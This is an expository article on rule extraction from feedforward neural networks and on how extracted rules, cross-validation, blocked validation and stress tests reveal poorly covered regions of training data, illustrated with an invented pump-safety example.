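# Using rules extracted from neural networks to find gaps in training data and predict failures of generalisation

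## What extracted rules are and why they were proposed as a check on generalisation

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into symbolic statements of the form "if these conditions hold for the input, the output is this". *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on such methods. It dates the first method to 1988 and describes a busy decade after it, a decline, and a recent revival as opaque models spread into sensitive uses. Most of this work aims to explain how a network arrives at its answers, for example to a doctor or an engineer. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle, 1995) proposed another use for the rules. Someone who can read what a network does across all its possible inputs may be able to see where it will go wrong and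 which data its builders failed to collect.

### Networks, training data and generalisation

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. In a feedforward network, the kind that most extraction methods address, the units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed function that maps the total into a range such as 0 to 1. The last layer produces the network's output.

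To train a network, its builders assemble training data, a list of example inputs with the correct answer for each, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps until the network's answers come close to the correct ones. Success on these examples proves little. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls it trivially easy to give the right answer for examples in the training set. The interesting quantity is generalisation, which is performance on inputs outside that set. A generalisation failure is a wrong output on an input that belongs to the task but was not in the training data.

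Craven also points out that infinitely many models fit any fixed set of examples, so every learning algorithm has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some of those models. The models that fit the examples can differ little where examples lie close together, but where there are almost none, the chosen model's output depends almost entirely on the inductive bias.

In the common multilayer network, part of that bias comes from the shape of the boundaries between classes. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, in *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, describe how such a network separates classes with hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries that extend without limit through the input space. A boundary fitted to data in one region therefore also determines the network's answers in distant regions, and they say this causes extrapolation problems.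 They contrast this with radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds only to inputs near its own centre.

### An invented example: the pump

Suppose a network classifies a pump's settings as "safe" or "unsafe" from temperature T and pressure P, both in arbitrary units. A setting is unsafe when P exceeds 6, or when T exceeds 60 and P exceeds 3, but the network's builders do not know this. They have a log of 1,000 correctly labelled settings, produced by operators who lower the pressure whenever the pump runs hot.

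| Region | Training examples | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P at most 3 | 600 | safe | safe |
| P above 3 and at most 6, T at most 60 | 218 | safe | safe |
| P above 3 and at most 6, T above 60 (the "hot corner") | 2 | unsafe | safe |
| P above 6 | 180 | unsafe | unsafe |

A network trained on this log learns a single boundary, at P = 6, for all temperatures. Only two examples in a thousand fall on the wrong side of it. The extracted rules would be "if P is at most 6, safe" and "if P is above 6, unsafe".

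The log doesn't show the danger because the operators avoid it by lowering the pressure. The network's mistake hardly matters while they keep doing this, but a new crew, or an automatic controller that relies on the network, could bring the pump into the hot corner every day. The hot corner is a poorly covered region, meaning one that can occur in use but has little or no support. Support is the number of training examples that fall in a region. According to TU Delft's *Is my prediction valid?* (2021), measurements from experimental and industrial installations are often uneven, with clusters and holes, and a model's predictions inside the holes can be invalid.

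### A rule covers a region

Craven defines the extraction task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description of what the network computes that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Because the description is of the network, it can be accurate even where the network is wrong about pumps.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule more formally, as a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is an input, N(x) is the network's output for it, φ is a condition on the input alone and ψ is a condition on the output alone. The rule is true of the network only if it holds for every input. For the pump, φ is "P is at most 6" and ψ is "the output is safe". The formula doesn't include the correct answer for x, so the rule can be true of the network but false of the pump.

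The condition φ, the rule's antecedent, defines a region made up of all the inputs that satisfy it. With two inputs, one can draw the region on paper, with T on the horizontal axis and P on the vertical. "P is at most 6" covers everything on or below a horizontal line, and adding "T is above 60" removes the left part. A valid rule gives the network's output at every point in its region, including points nobody has measured, whereas a test example checks the network at a single point.

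Craven works through a network small enough to check by hand. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each either true (1) or false (0), with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The output is true when the weighted sum plus the bias exceeds zero. One extracted rule is that if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the output is true. The sum is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because x4 has zero weight and x3 can only add 4. Without the condition on x5 the rule would be invalid, because the sum drops to −3 when x5 is true and x3 is false. Two further rules give a true output when x1, x2 and x3 are all true, and when x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false. Together, the three rules cover exactly the 8 of the 32 possible inputs for which the network's output is true.

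That derivation used no training examples. The rules follow from the weights, so they also hold for combinations of inputs that the training data never contained. Predicting a network's failures from its rules depends on this property, which some extraction methods lack. Craven reports that one of the earliest methods, which Saito and Nakano published in 1988, kept its search manageable by trying only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training set. If no example had x1 and x2 both true, the method never considered a rule that required both, so the rule set omitted any behaviour specific to that combination.

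Larger networks rarely produce such tidy results. Thrun developed validity interval analysis, which passes ranges of values through the layers to produce rules that are provably correct for the network. Many other methods produce rules that only approximate the network.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A rule set extracted from a network can be wrong about the world or about the network itself. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich define the measures used for each in their chapter of Dybowski and Gant's *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (2001). Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the percentage of test examples that the rules and the network classify the same way, whether or not that classification is correct.

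On the pump log, the rule "if P is at most 6, safe" and its companion agree with the network on all 1,000 settings, so their fidelity is 100%. Their accuracy is 99.8%, because they mislabel the two settings in the hot corner. A second rule set adds the exception "unless T is above 60 and P is above 3", which raises accuracy to 100% but lowers fidelity to 99.8%. The second set is the better replacement for the network, but an engineer who wants to know where the network will fail needs the first, because the second doesn't reproduce the network's error.

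Researchers have not always ranked the two measures in that order. McGarry and his co-authors remark that extraction often yields rules more accurate than the original network, and they think the gain in accuracy makes up for the lost fidelity. That is a reasonable trade for data mining but a bad one for checking generalisation.

Definitions of coverage differ in strength. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* describes an ideal rule set as always correct about the network, small, easy to obtain, and wide enough that at least one rule determines the output for every input. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a weaker measure called completeness, which is the share of the input examples that the rules cover. If the pump log had no examples from the hot corner, a rule set that left the corner out could still score 100% on completeness.

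### The proposal and its precursors

Researchers first used extracted rules to explain a network's conclusions. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes a medical system by Stephen Gallant from the late 1980s, whose network connected symptoms, diseases and treatments. The system could ask the user for missing facts and print an if-then rule to justify a conclusion. Doctors judged the rules reasonable, but Gallant thought many were not pertinent and offered the system as an aid to people who build expert systems by hand.

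Bochereau and Bourgine came closer to the question of where a network can be trusted in their 1990 conference paper, "Rule extraction and validity domain on a multilayer neural network". Baron describes the rule-extraction part of this line of work, in which a network learned to choose the opening bid for a hand of bridge. Bochereau and Bourgine replaced weights of nearly equal size with their average, which made it possible to tell what the hidden units, those between input and output, were computing. The input to one of them rose linearly with the number of points in the hand, and others counted the cards in each suit. The two researchers worked out which hands would push each unit past a threshold, and from this derived bidding rules that they could compare with those of an expert system.

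Later work on models fitted to data uses "validity domain", the other half of the title, to mean the part of input space close enough to the data for predictions to be reliable. One version is the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. The hull excludes inputs far outside the data, but it can entirely contain a gap between clusters, like the one in the pump log.

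A patent application with a priority date of July 1990, *A Neural Network with Expert System Functionality* (1994), also dealt with both rules and trustworthiness. It covers a method for turning any trained feedforward network into if-then rules and for computing confidence measures. The patent office's search report lists the Bochereau paper as background.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle went beyond judging a network's answers and proposed using extracted rules to repair its training data. Their 2001 chapter restates the argument in three sentences, as one of six benefits of rule extraction, which also include explaining answers to users and discovering unknown relationships in data. When the training data are limited or unrepresentative, it is difficult to determine when generalisation can fail, even with evaluation methods such as cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the data into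 parts, tests the network on each part after training it on the others, and averages the results, so every test example comes from the same collection as the training examples. Extracted rules may enable an experienced user to "anticipate or predict a set of circumstances under which generalization failure can occur". Alternatively, the user may be able to find regions of input space with too few training examples and add data there.

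These two procedures require different amounts of knowledge, as the pump example shows. In the first, an engineer reads the rule "if P is at most 6, safe" and notices that temperature is missing. She knows that heat weakens seals, so she predicts trouble at high temperature and moderate pressure without looking at the logged settings. In the second, she counts the logged examples under the rule in separate temperature bands, finds only two at high temperature and moderate pressure, and orders more measurements. The second procedure requires less knowledge of pumps, but she still has to think of dividing the count by temperature, because the rule doesn't mention it. Both procedures therefore depend heavily on the user being "experienced", as the chapter puts it.

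McGarry and colleagues also say that rule extraction may expose deficiencies and noisy examples in the original training set, so that its owners can extend the set and remove the noisy examples. Their experiments compared the number, accuracy and coverage of rules extracted from two kinds of network, using a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem and Fisher's measurements of iris flowers. They did not collect new data in response to a rule and retrain the networks. Craven expected readable models to improve accuracy in a different way, by giving insight into which input features to use.

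According to the 2001 chapter, the algorithms available at the time did not prove that a network meets a specification, although comparing the extracted rules with the specification may do part of that work indirectly. The chapter suggests that a reader of the rules may be able to tell where the network gives correct outputs, false alarms and misses. The reader would need another source for the correct answers, because the rules contain only the network's answers. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), which the same three researchers wrote with Mostefa Golea, still called for a consistent theoretical basis for what had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

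The chapter also describes a difficulty without connecting it to the proposal. An exhaustive search for rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical algorithms take short cuts that make them more likely to overlook important rules represented by only a few examples. This would do no harm in the pump network, because a single simple rule covers both the hot corner and everything around it. But if a network had learned some odd behaviour in a region with few training examples, the rule describing that behaviour would be among the easiest to miss.

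## Why cross-validation and other average scores miss failures in rare regions

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's warning about cross-validation rests mainly on how the score is averaged. Each kind of input counts in proportion to its share of the data, so a rare kind hardly affects the score, however badly the network handles it.

### K-fold cross-validation step by step

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, set out the standard procedure. An analyst divides n labelled examples at random into K equal parts, called folds. She sets the first fold aside, trains a model on the rest, and records a loss for each example in the fold. In classification, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. She then does the same with every other fold. At the end each example has one loss, e₁ to eₙ, from a model that did not train on it, and the estimate is the mean:

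estimated error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

For the pump log with K = 10, each round trains a network on 900 settings and tests it on the other 100. The builders then usually discard the ten networks and train a final one on all 1,000 settings. Suppose the ten networks put their boundaries slightly above or below P = 6, and so together misclassify 18 of the 998 ordinary settings, all near the boundary. They also misclassify both settings in the hot corner, which makes 20 errors in 1,000, or an accuracy of 98.0%.

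In about nine out of ten random splits, the two hot-corner settings fall in different folds, so the network tested on one has trained on the other. In this example, one such setting among 900 is not enough to bend the boundary.

### Error as a sum over regions

Divide the input space into regions R₁ to Rₖ that do not overlap and together cover everything. The expected error is then

P(R₁) × err(R₁) + P(R₂) × err(R₂) + … + P(Rₖ) × err(Rₖ)

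where P(R) is the probability that an input falls in region R and err(R) is the error rate on inputs that do. Cross-validation puts each region's share of the examples in place of its probability. For the pump, the ordinary settings contribute 0.998 × 1.8% and the hot corner contributes 0.002 × 100%, which gives 2.0%.

The corner can change this total by at most its own share, 0.2 percentage points. If the networks had classified both of its settings correctly, the accuracy would have been 98.2%. The usual standard error for a 2% error rate measured on 1,000 examples is about 0.44 points, so the difference between always and never failing in the corner is smaller than the noise in the score.

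The weights belong to the log, and a new crew brings new ones. If the error rates within the two regions stay the same, the overall error depends on how often the pump enters the corner:

| Share of inputs in the hot corner | Overall error |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (as in the log) | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 31.3% |

Theoretical guarantees leave similar room for failure. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) describes a standard called "probably approximately correct" learning. In the survey's example, a model meets the standard if fewer than 1% of unseen cases carry more than a 5% chance of error. The standard doesn't limit errors within that 1%. The hot corner holds about a fifth as many cases, so a model could fail on all of them and still meet the standard. Textbooks more often state the guarantee as a cap on the average error, but a network can stay under that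 cap while failing everywhere in a region whose share of cases is smaller than the cap.

Averaging over groups instead of examples gives each group the same weight. If the 18 ordinary errors divide evenly between the two sides of P = 6, the four regions of the pump table have accuracies of 100%, 95.9%, 0% and 95.0%, and their average is 73%, which is low enough to notice. But someone has to define the hot corner as a group first, and a quarter of the score then depends on two examples.

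*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows how unreliable such a score can be. The study used average group accuracy to choose among models corrected for spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in most of the training data but not in the task itself. In all but one of its datasets, the minority groups had only two samples. The corrected models' validation scores significantly overestimated their test performance, and for datasets with more complex confounders they were sometimes misleading about which settings were best. The study notes that a long search may find a model that classifies both minority samples correctly by chance. On the pump, a network that fails on half of the hot corner has a one in four chance of getting both logged settings right. Among ten such networks with independent errors, there is a 94%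 chance that at least one gets both right.

### Regions with no examples at all

A region with no examples contributes nothing to the estimate, and its error rate is unknown. The data still limit how probable the region can be, if they are independent random draws from the inputs the network will receive. If a region has probability p, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The draws would all miss a region more probable than this less than 5% of the time.

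Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom claimed zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, where n is above 30, the 95% confidence interval for its risk still reaches 3/n.

A region that 1,000 random draws have missed may therefore hold about 0.3% of the probability. A controller that consulted the network once a minute would enter a region of that size about four times a day. Even if the network were wrong every time in that region, its average error would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

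The limit applies to one region chosen in advance. If the input space consists of 1,000 equally likely regions, 1,000 random draws will leave about 37% of them empty, so the empty regions together hold about 37% of the probability. The pump log is also not a random sample of future use, so we can't use it to put a limit on how often a new crew will enter the hot corner.

The rule also works within regions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies it to age and gender subgroups. The pump log has 600 settings with P at most 3 and no errors among them, so the error rate there is probably below 0.5%. The hot corner has only two settings, too few for the approximation, so the exact calculation replaces it. Even if the networks had classified both settings correctly, an error rate as high as 78% would still be compatible with the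 result.

### Which model's error the estimate describes

Bates and his co-authors distinguish the error of the particular model an analyst has trained from the average error of the models that the same algorithm would produce from other datasets of the same size, drawn from the same population. Someone about to deploy a network cares about the error of that network, but cross-validation is better at estimating the average.

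They prove this for ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed noise. For fixed inputs, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values. The model's true error depends only on the coefficients and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate contains no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual. The proof does not cover neural networks, where the size of the problem has to be measured. For the pump, averaging over other datasets would not help anyway, because other logs from the same operators would have the same gap.

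Confidence intervals from cross-validation also tend to be too narrow. Each example is used for both training and testing, so the results from different folds are correlated, and the usual formula ignores this correlation. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals had 55% coverage across 2,047 tabular datasets. Bates and colleagues offer a nested form of cross-validation that gives approximately correct coverage in many of their examples, but its intervals still describe only the average error.

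### Holding out whole blocks

Random folds create a further problem when neighbouring examples are similar. If the pump's log has one entry a minute, almost every test setting has a near copy in the training folds. Blocked cross-validation keeps neighbours together, for example by holding out a whole week, site or stretch of country at a time.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured the difference with an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict forest biomass from satellite and environmental variables. With ten random folds, R² was 0.53, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in biomass. With 44 geographic clusters as folds, R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose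 from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, not much better than the error of 82 tonnes they got by always predicting the average.

They then tested one location at a time and removed all training data within a set distance of it. R² was about 0.15 with a gap of 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only map coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The random forest had mainly used the satellite and climate variables to identify where a pixel was, which let it reproduce the biomass of nearby training pixels.

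Later work has found similar gaps and refined the method. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) predicted non-return rates for geographic tracts, with a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points under random folds and 5.0 when each fold was one contiguous region. Removing neighbours also shrinks the training set, which can lower a score by itself. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) removes the same number of land parcels at random and trains a second model at each buffer distance to separate the two effects.

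In time-ordered data, the equivalent is to train on the past and test on the future. Roth found that random folds inflated AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by an average of 0.023 on datasets with genuine drift over time. Datasets without it showed almost no inflation, so blocking matters only where the data have the structure that random folds destroy.

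Spatial blocking can also overestimate error. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) simulated biomass mapping in the Amazon basin, where the true error was known everywhere. Random folds underestimated the error when the training points were clustered. Spatial blocks overestimated it when the points were a random sample of the area, because they made the test harder than the actual mapping task. The paper's preferred method chooses folds so that test points lie about as far from training data as the places on the finished map do. It gave reliable estimates in every scenario except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region, where all three kinds of cross-validation underestimated the error. The paper recommends limiting both the predictions and the accuracy claim to inputs similar enough to the training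 data, by a distance-based measure. It adds that only a probability sample from the whole prediction area gives an unbiased estimate.

Blocked folds detect when a model succeeds by copying neighbouring training points, but they are much less reliable at finding poorly covered regions. Ploton and colleagues discarded any test location whose environmental or satellite values fell outside the range of the remaining training data, to keep extrapolation errors from inflating the result. That suited their question, but it removed the cases that someone looking for gaps in the data would want to keep.

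Withholding a named group from training may not create a gap in the data either. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests that withheld groups such as all materials containing a given element. On one large database, their best network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements. Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the remaining training data covered well. The tests with poor results, such as those for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, contained mainly materials outside the training domain.

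In the pump example, blocking by the right variable can still mislead. Suppose the log has 202 settings with T above 60, of which 200 are at low pressure and two are in the hot corner. An engineer who suspects that heat matters holds out all 202. The network trained on the cooler settings still learns a boundary at P = 6. It classifies the 200 low-pressure settings correctly and the two in the hot corner incorrectly, so it scores 99.0%, which is better than its score with random folds.

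### Data from another site

External validation tests a model on data that other people collected, at another place or with other equipment, so many things change at once, including some that nobody thought of. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tried to match the original collection protocol. Roth recounts that every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original.

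In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of the LibriSpeech corpus, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a separate dataset, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and choosing the run with the best LibriSpeech score would have meant choosing the worst of the six. On a third dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the models served worst, varied by 4.68 points between runs.

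However, an average score on an outside dataset weights each region by its share of that dataset's examples, so it can also hide failures in rare regions. If the operators at a second plant also lower the pressure when the pump runs hot, their log will have almost no records of a hot pump at high pressure, and the network will score well again. Even if the score drops, the drop alone doesn't identify which inputs caused it.

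Outside data also need correct labels, which cost money. Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of these methods, reports that current ones fail on datasets whose subpopulations involve a strong spurious correlation. The pump log has such a correlation, since high temperature almost always comes with low pressure.

### Networks that tie on held-out data

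*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains how models with equal scores can behave differently. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which of these models it returns.

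One of their illustrations is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. For example, the invented values β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data. The first pair predicts a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second predicts a peak below 5%. Cross-validation on the early counts can't distinguish between them.

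Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. The scores of ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this to medical imaging research, where variation between seeds means that researchers need more evidence to claim that one model outperforms another.

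To separate models that tie, D'Amour and his co-authors use three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test computes the score separately for each subgroup of an ordinary test set.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as pixelation or a new camera.
- A contrastive test modifies single inputs and checks whether the output changes when it should, or stays the same when it should.

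Testing subgroups separately can reveal large failures that a good average hides, as long as each subgroup is labelled and has enough examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a standard image model classified only 57.3% of the worst-performing group correctly on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background. To find exceptions to this pattern without group labels, Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to the training inputs of a finished model and notes which predictions change. Retraining with more weight on those examples raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels. The method can only find exceptions that are in the training data, so it would miss a region with no training examples.

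Comparing networks trained with different seeds also cannot reveal a fault that they all share. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any network trained on those data could score better by using them. Similarly, if every seed produces a flat boundary at P = 6, fifty pump networks will make the same wrong predictions in the hot corner.

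A contrastive test would immediately reveal the pump network's failure. The engineer takes a safe setting from the log, with P = 5 and T = 40, raises T to 80, and sees that the network still outputs "safe". She needs no new measurements if she already knows that this setting is dangerous, but she does have to think of changing the temperature while keeping the pressure fixed. The extracted rules could give her the idea, because they leave out temperature.

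## How rules are extracted from a feedforward network

The pump network's rules are easy to write down because the network has only two inputs and one boundary. Most networks have hundreds or thousands of weights, and extraction methods differ in how they handle them. Where a method gets its information matters when looking for gaps in training data, because if it uses only the training examples, its rules for other inputs are guesses about what the network does there.

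Surveys usually sort rule-extraction methods by whether they look inside the network, a scheme that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define its three classes. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then chain these together to link the network's inputs to its outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and relate its outputs directly to its inputs. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce rules only about inputs and outputs.

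The labels can be hard to apply. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) lists Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, although the method needs the network's weights. A user also can't tell from the label whether the rules hold outside the training data, because a method can examine every unit using only the training examples.

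### Reading rules from the weights

Suppose a unit has three inputs, each either true (1) or false (0) and each with a weight of 4. The unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold of 6. One true input gives a sum of 4, two give 8 and three give 12, so the unit is on whenever at least two inputs are true.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compare two algorithms that find such rules automatically. SUBSET, their version of an approach Saito and Nakano had used, searches for sets of incoming links whose weights add up to more than the threshold. For this unit it rejects the single links, accepts the three pairs, and discards the set of all three because the pairs already cover it. This gives three rules, such as "if x1 and x2 are true, the unit is on". Their own algorithm, MofN, expresses the same behaviour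 as the single rule "if at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3 are true, the unit is on".

Like the rules from Craven's five-input network, this rule holds for combinations that no training example contains, such as x1 and x3 true with x2 false.

Negative weights require a further search. If the unit has a fourth input, x4, with a weight of −4, two true inputs among the first three produce a sum of 8 when x4 is false but only 4 when x4 is true. For each sufficient set of positive links, SUBSET therefore searches for the smallest sets of negative links that could cancel it, and adds the condition that none of them does. Describing the unit's complete behaviour takes four ordinary rules, or one rule in the other notation: "if at least 3 of x1, x2, x3 and not-x4 are true, the unit is on".

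This arithmetic is exact only if every input to the unit is close to 0 or 1. Binary inputs to the network meet this condition, but Craven objects that hidden units often take intermediate values. Towell and Shavlik also warn that links with low weights, each too weak to appear in a rule, can together change a unit's output.

The number of possible subsets doubles with each additional link, so SUBSET has to limit how many it collects. Even with a limit, it produced more than 300 rules for each of two DNA-classification tasks. MofN reduces the work by treating links of similar weight as interchangeable:

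1. It groups the links into a unit by weight, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. It replaces each weight with the average for its group.
3. It eliminates groups that seem not to matter.
4. It retrains the units' biases while holding the weights fixed.
5. It writes each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. It simplifies these rules to the "at least m of n" form where it can.

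In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has three links with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 10.5, and two heavy links alone add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between those totals, the light links can never change the outcome, so MofN drops them and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3".

That elimination uses only the weights, but step 3 also tests the groups on the training examples. MofN runs the examples through the network and sets each group's contribution to zero in turn. If zeroing a group never switches a unit on or off, MofN removes that group.

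The test can delete a condition that someone looking for gaps needs. Suppose x4 was false in every training example, and its weight of −4 came from the expert knowledge that Towell and Shavlik build into their networks before training. Zeroing that link changes nothing on the training data, so MofN removes it and outputs the rule "at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3". This rule is correct for every training example, but it disagrees with the network whenever x4 and exactly two of the others are true. SUBSET would keep the condition if its search reached it.

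Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples of their two DNA tasks. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences where a gene's expression starts, and the other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the DNA that cells cut out when they make proteins. MofN's rules agreed with the network on 99% of promoter examples and 93% of splice-junction examples, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET.

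The MofN rules agreed with the network much less often on examples the network got wrong, giving the same answer for only 10% of them in the promoter task and 31% in the splice-junction task. The promoter task has two classes, so the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong answer, which means they corrected about 90% of the network's errors. Like the pump rule set with the added exception, these rules leave out the network's mistakes. The percentages may be based on few cases, since a trained network usually makes few errors on its own training examples.

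### Proving rules with intervals

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun presents his validity interval analysis, a method for networks whose hidden units take intermediate values and have no clear individual meaning. It gives every unit an interval that its output must lie in, then narrows the intervals by passing information through the layers in both directions.

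In the forward direction, the analysis computes the smallest and largest weighted sum that each unit could receive, given the intervals of the units that feed it. It then applies the unit's function to both sums. Because the function always rises, the results are the lower and upper ends of the unit's new output interval. In the backward direction, the analysis uses a unit's interval to limit the possible values of the units that feed it.

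The analysis computes each bound by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. It repeats both passes, and the intervals never widen.

To prove a rule, Thrun assumes that it has an exception and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the pump network has one hidden unit, with a weight of zero on temperature and an output of h = σ(2P − 12). The network's final output is σ(4 − 8h), and it classifies a setting as "safe" when this exceeds 0.5. Here σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5.

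The rule to test is "if P is at most 5, safe". An exception would need a final output of at most 0.5. Then 4 − 8h would be at most 0, so h would be at least 0.5. But if P is at most 5, then 2P − 12 is at most −2, so h is at most σ(−2), or about 0.12. No value of h meets both requirements, so the rule has no exceptions.

This proof covers all temperatures, including those in the hot corner. It needs no training examples, because each step removes only values that the network can't produce. An engineer who knows that hot settings above P = 3 are unsafe can also use it to prove that the network is wrong throughout the part of the hot corner up to P = 5.

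If the analysis finds no contradiction, the rule may still be true. Linear programming handles one layer of weights at a time, so it can allow combinations of hidden-unit values that no input would produce. As a result, the analysis sometimes fails to confirm a correct rule, and may confirm only a narrower one.

The analysis only checks rules, so candidate rules have to come from elsewhere. One way to find them is to start from a single input, treated as a rule that covers only that input, and widen its intervals step by step for as long as the proof succeeds. Another is to start from the rule "everything is safe" and split the input space wherever the proof fails. Thrun adds that candidates could also come from a decision tree trained on the same data.

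Thrun tested the first approach on a network trained on 8,192 examples to model a robot arm with five joints. A joint configuration was unsafe if it would drive the tip of the arm into the table. He picked random configurations that no earlier rule covered and grew a rule from each, so the rules did not have to start near training examples.

| Rules extracted | Share of possible configurations covered |
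|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Some of the rules were very general. For example, the network provably outputs "safe" whenever the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other joints. That rule covered 17.1% of the space. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, there were many rules, each covering little of the space. Most of the uncovered space therefore lies near that boundary, where even a slight inaccuracy in the network could make it classify a collision as "safe".

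Each proof requires many runs of linear programming, and Thrun said the search for rules could be very time-consuming. He also doubted that compact, accurate rules exist for every network, remarking that "neural networks are their own best description".

### Querying the network

Craven designed Trepan to work without looking at weights or hidden units. It makes membership queries, in which it generates an input, runs the network on it and records the resulting class. It uses the results to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class. Each path from the first test to a class can be read as a rule.

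An ordinary tree-learning algorithm divides the training examples between branches at each test, so it has fewer examples for choosing tests further down the tree. Trepan solves this by querying the network. It sets a minimum sample at every node, which was 10,000 in most of Craven's experiments. If 300 training examples reach a node, Trepan generates another 9,700 inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to that node, and the network classifies them. Trepan also replaces the training examples' original labels with the network's classifications, since the tree has to describe the network.

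To generate realistic inputs, Trepan models how often each feature takes each value in the training data. For a categorical feature, it uses the observed frequency of each category. For a continuous feature, it places a narrow bell curve on every recorded value and adds the curves together. It then draws a value for each feature separately, as if the features were independent.

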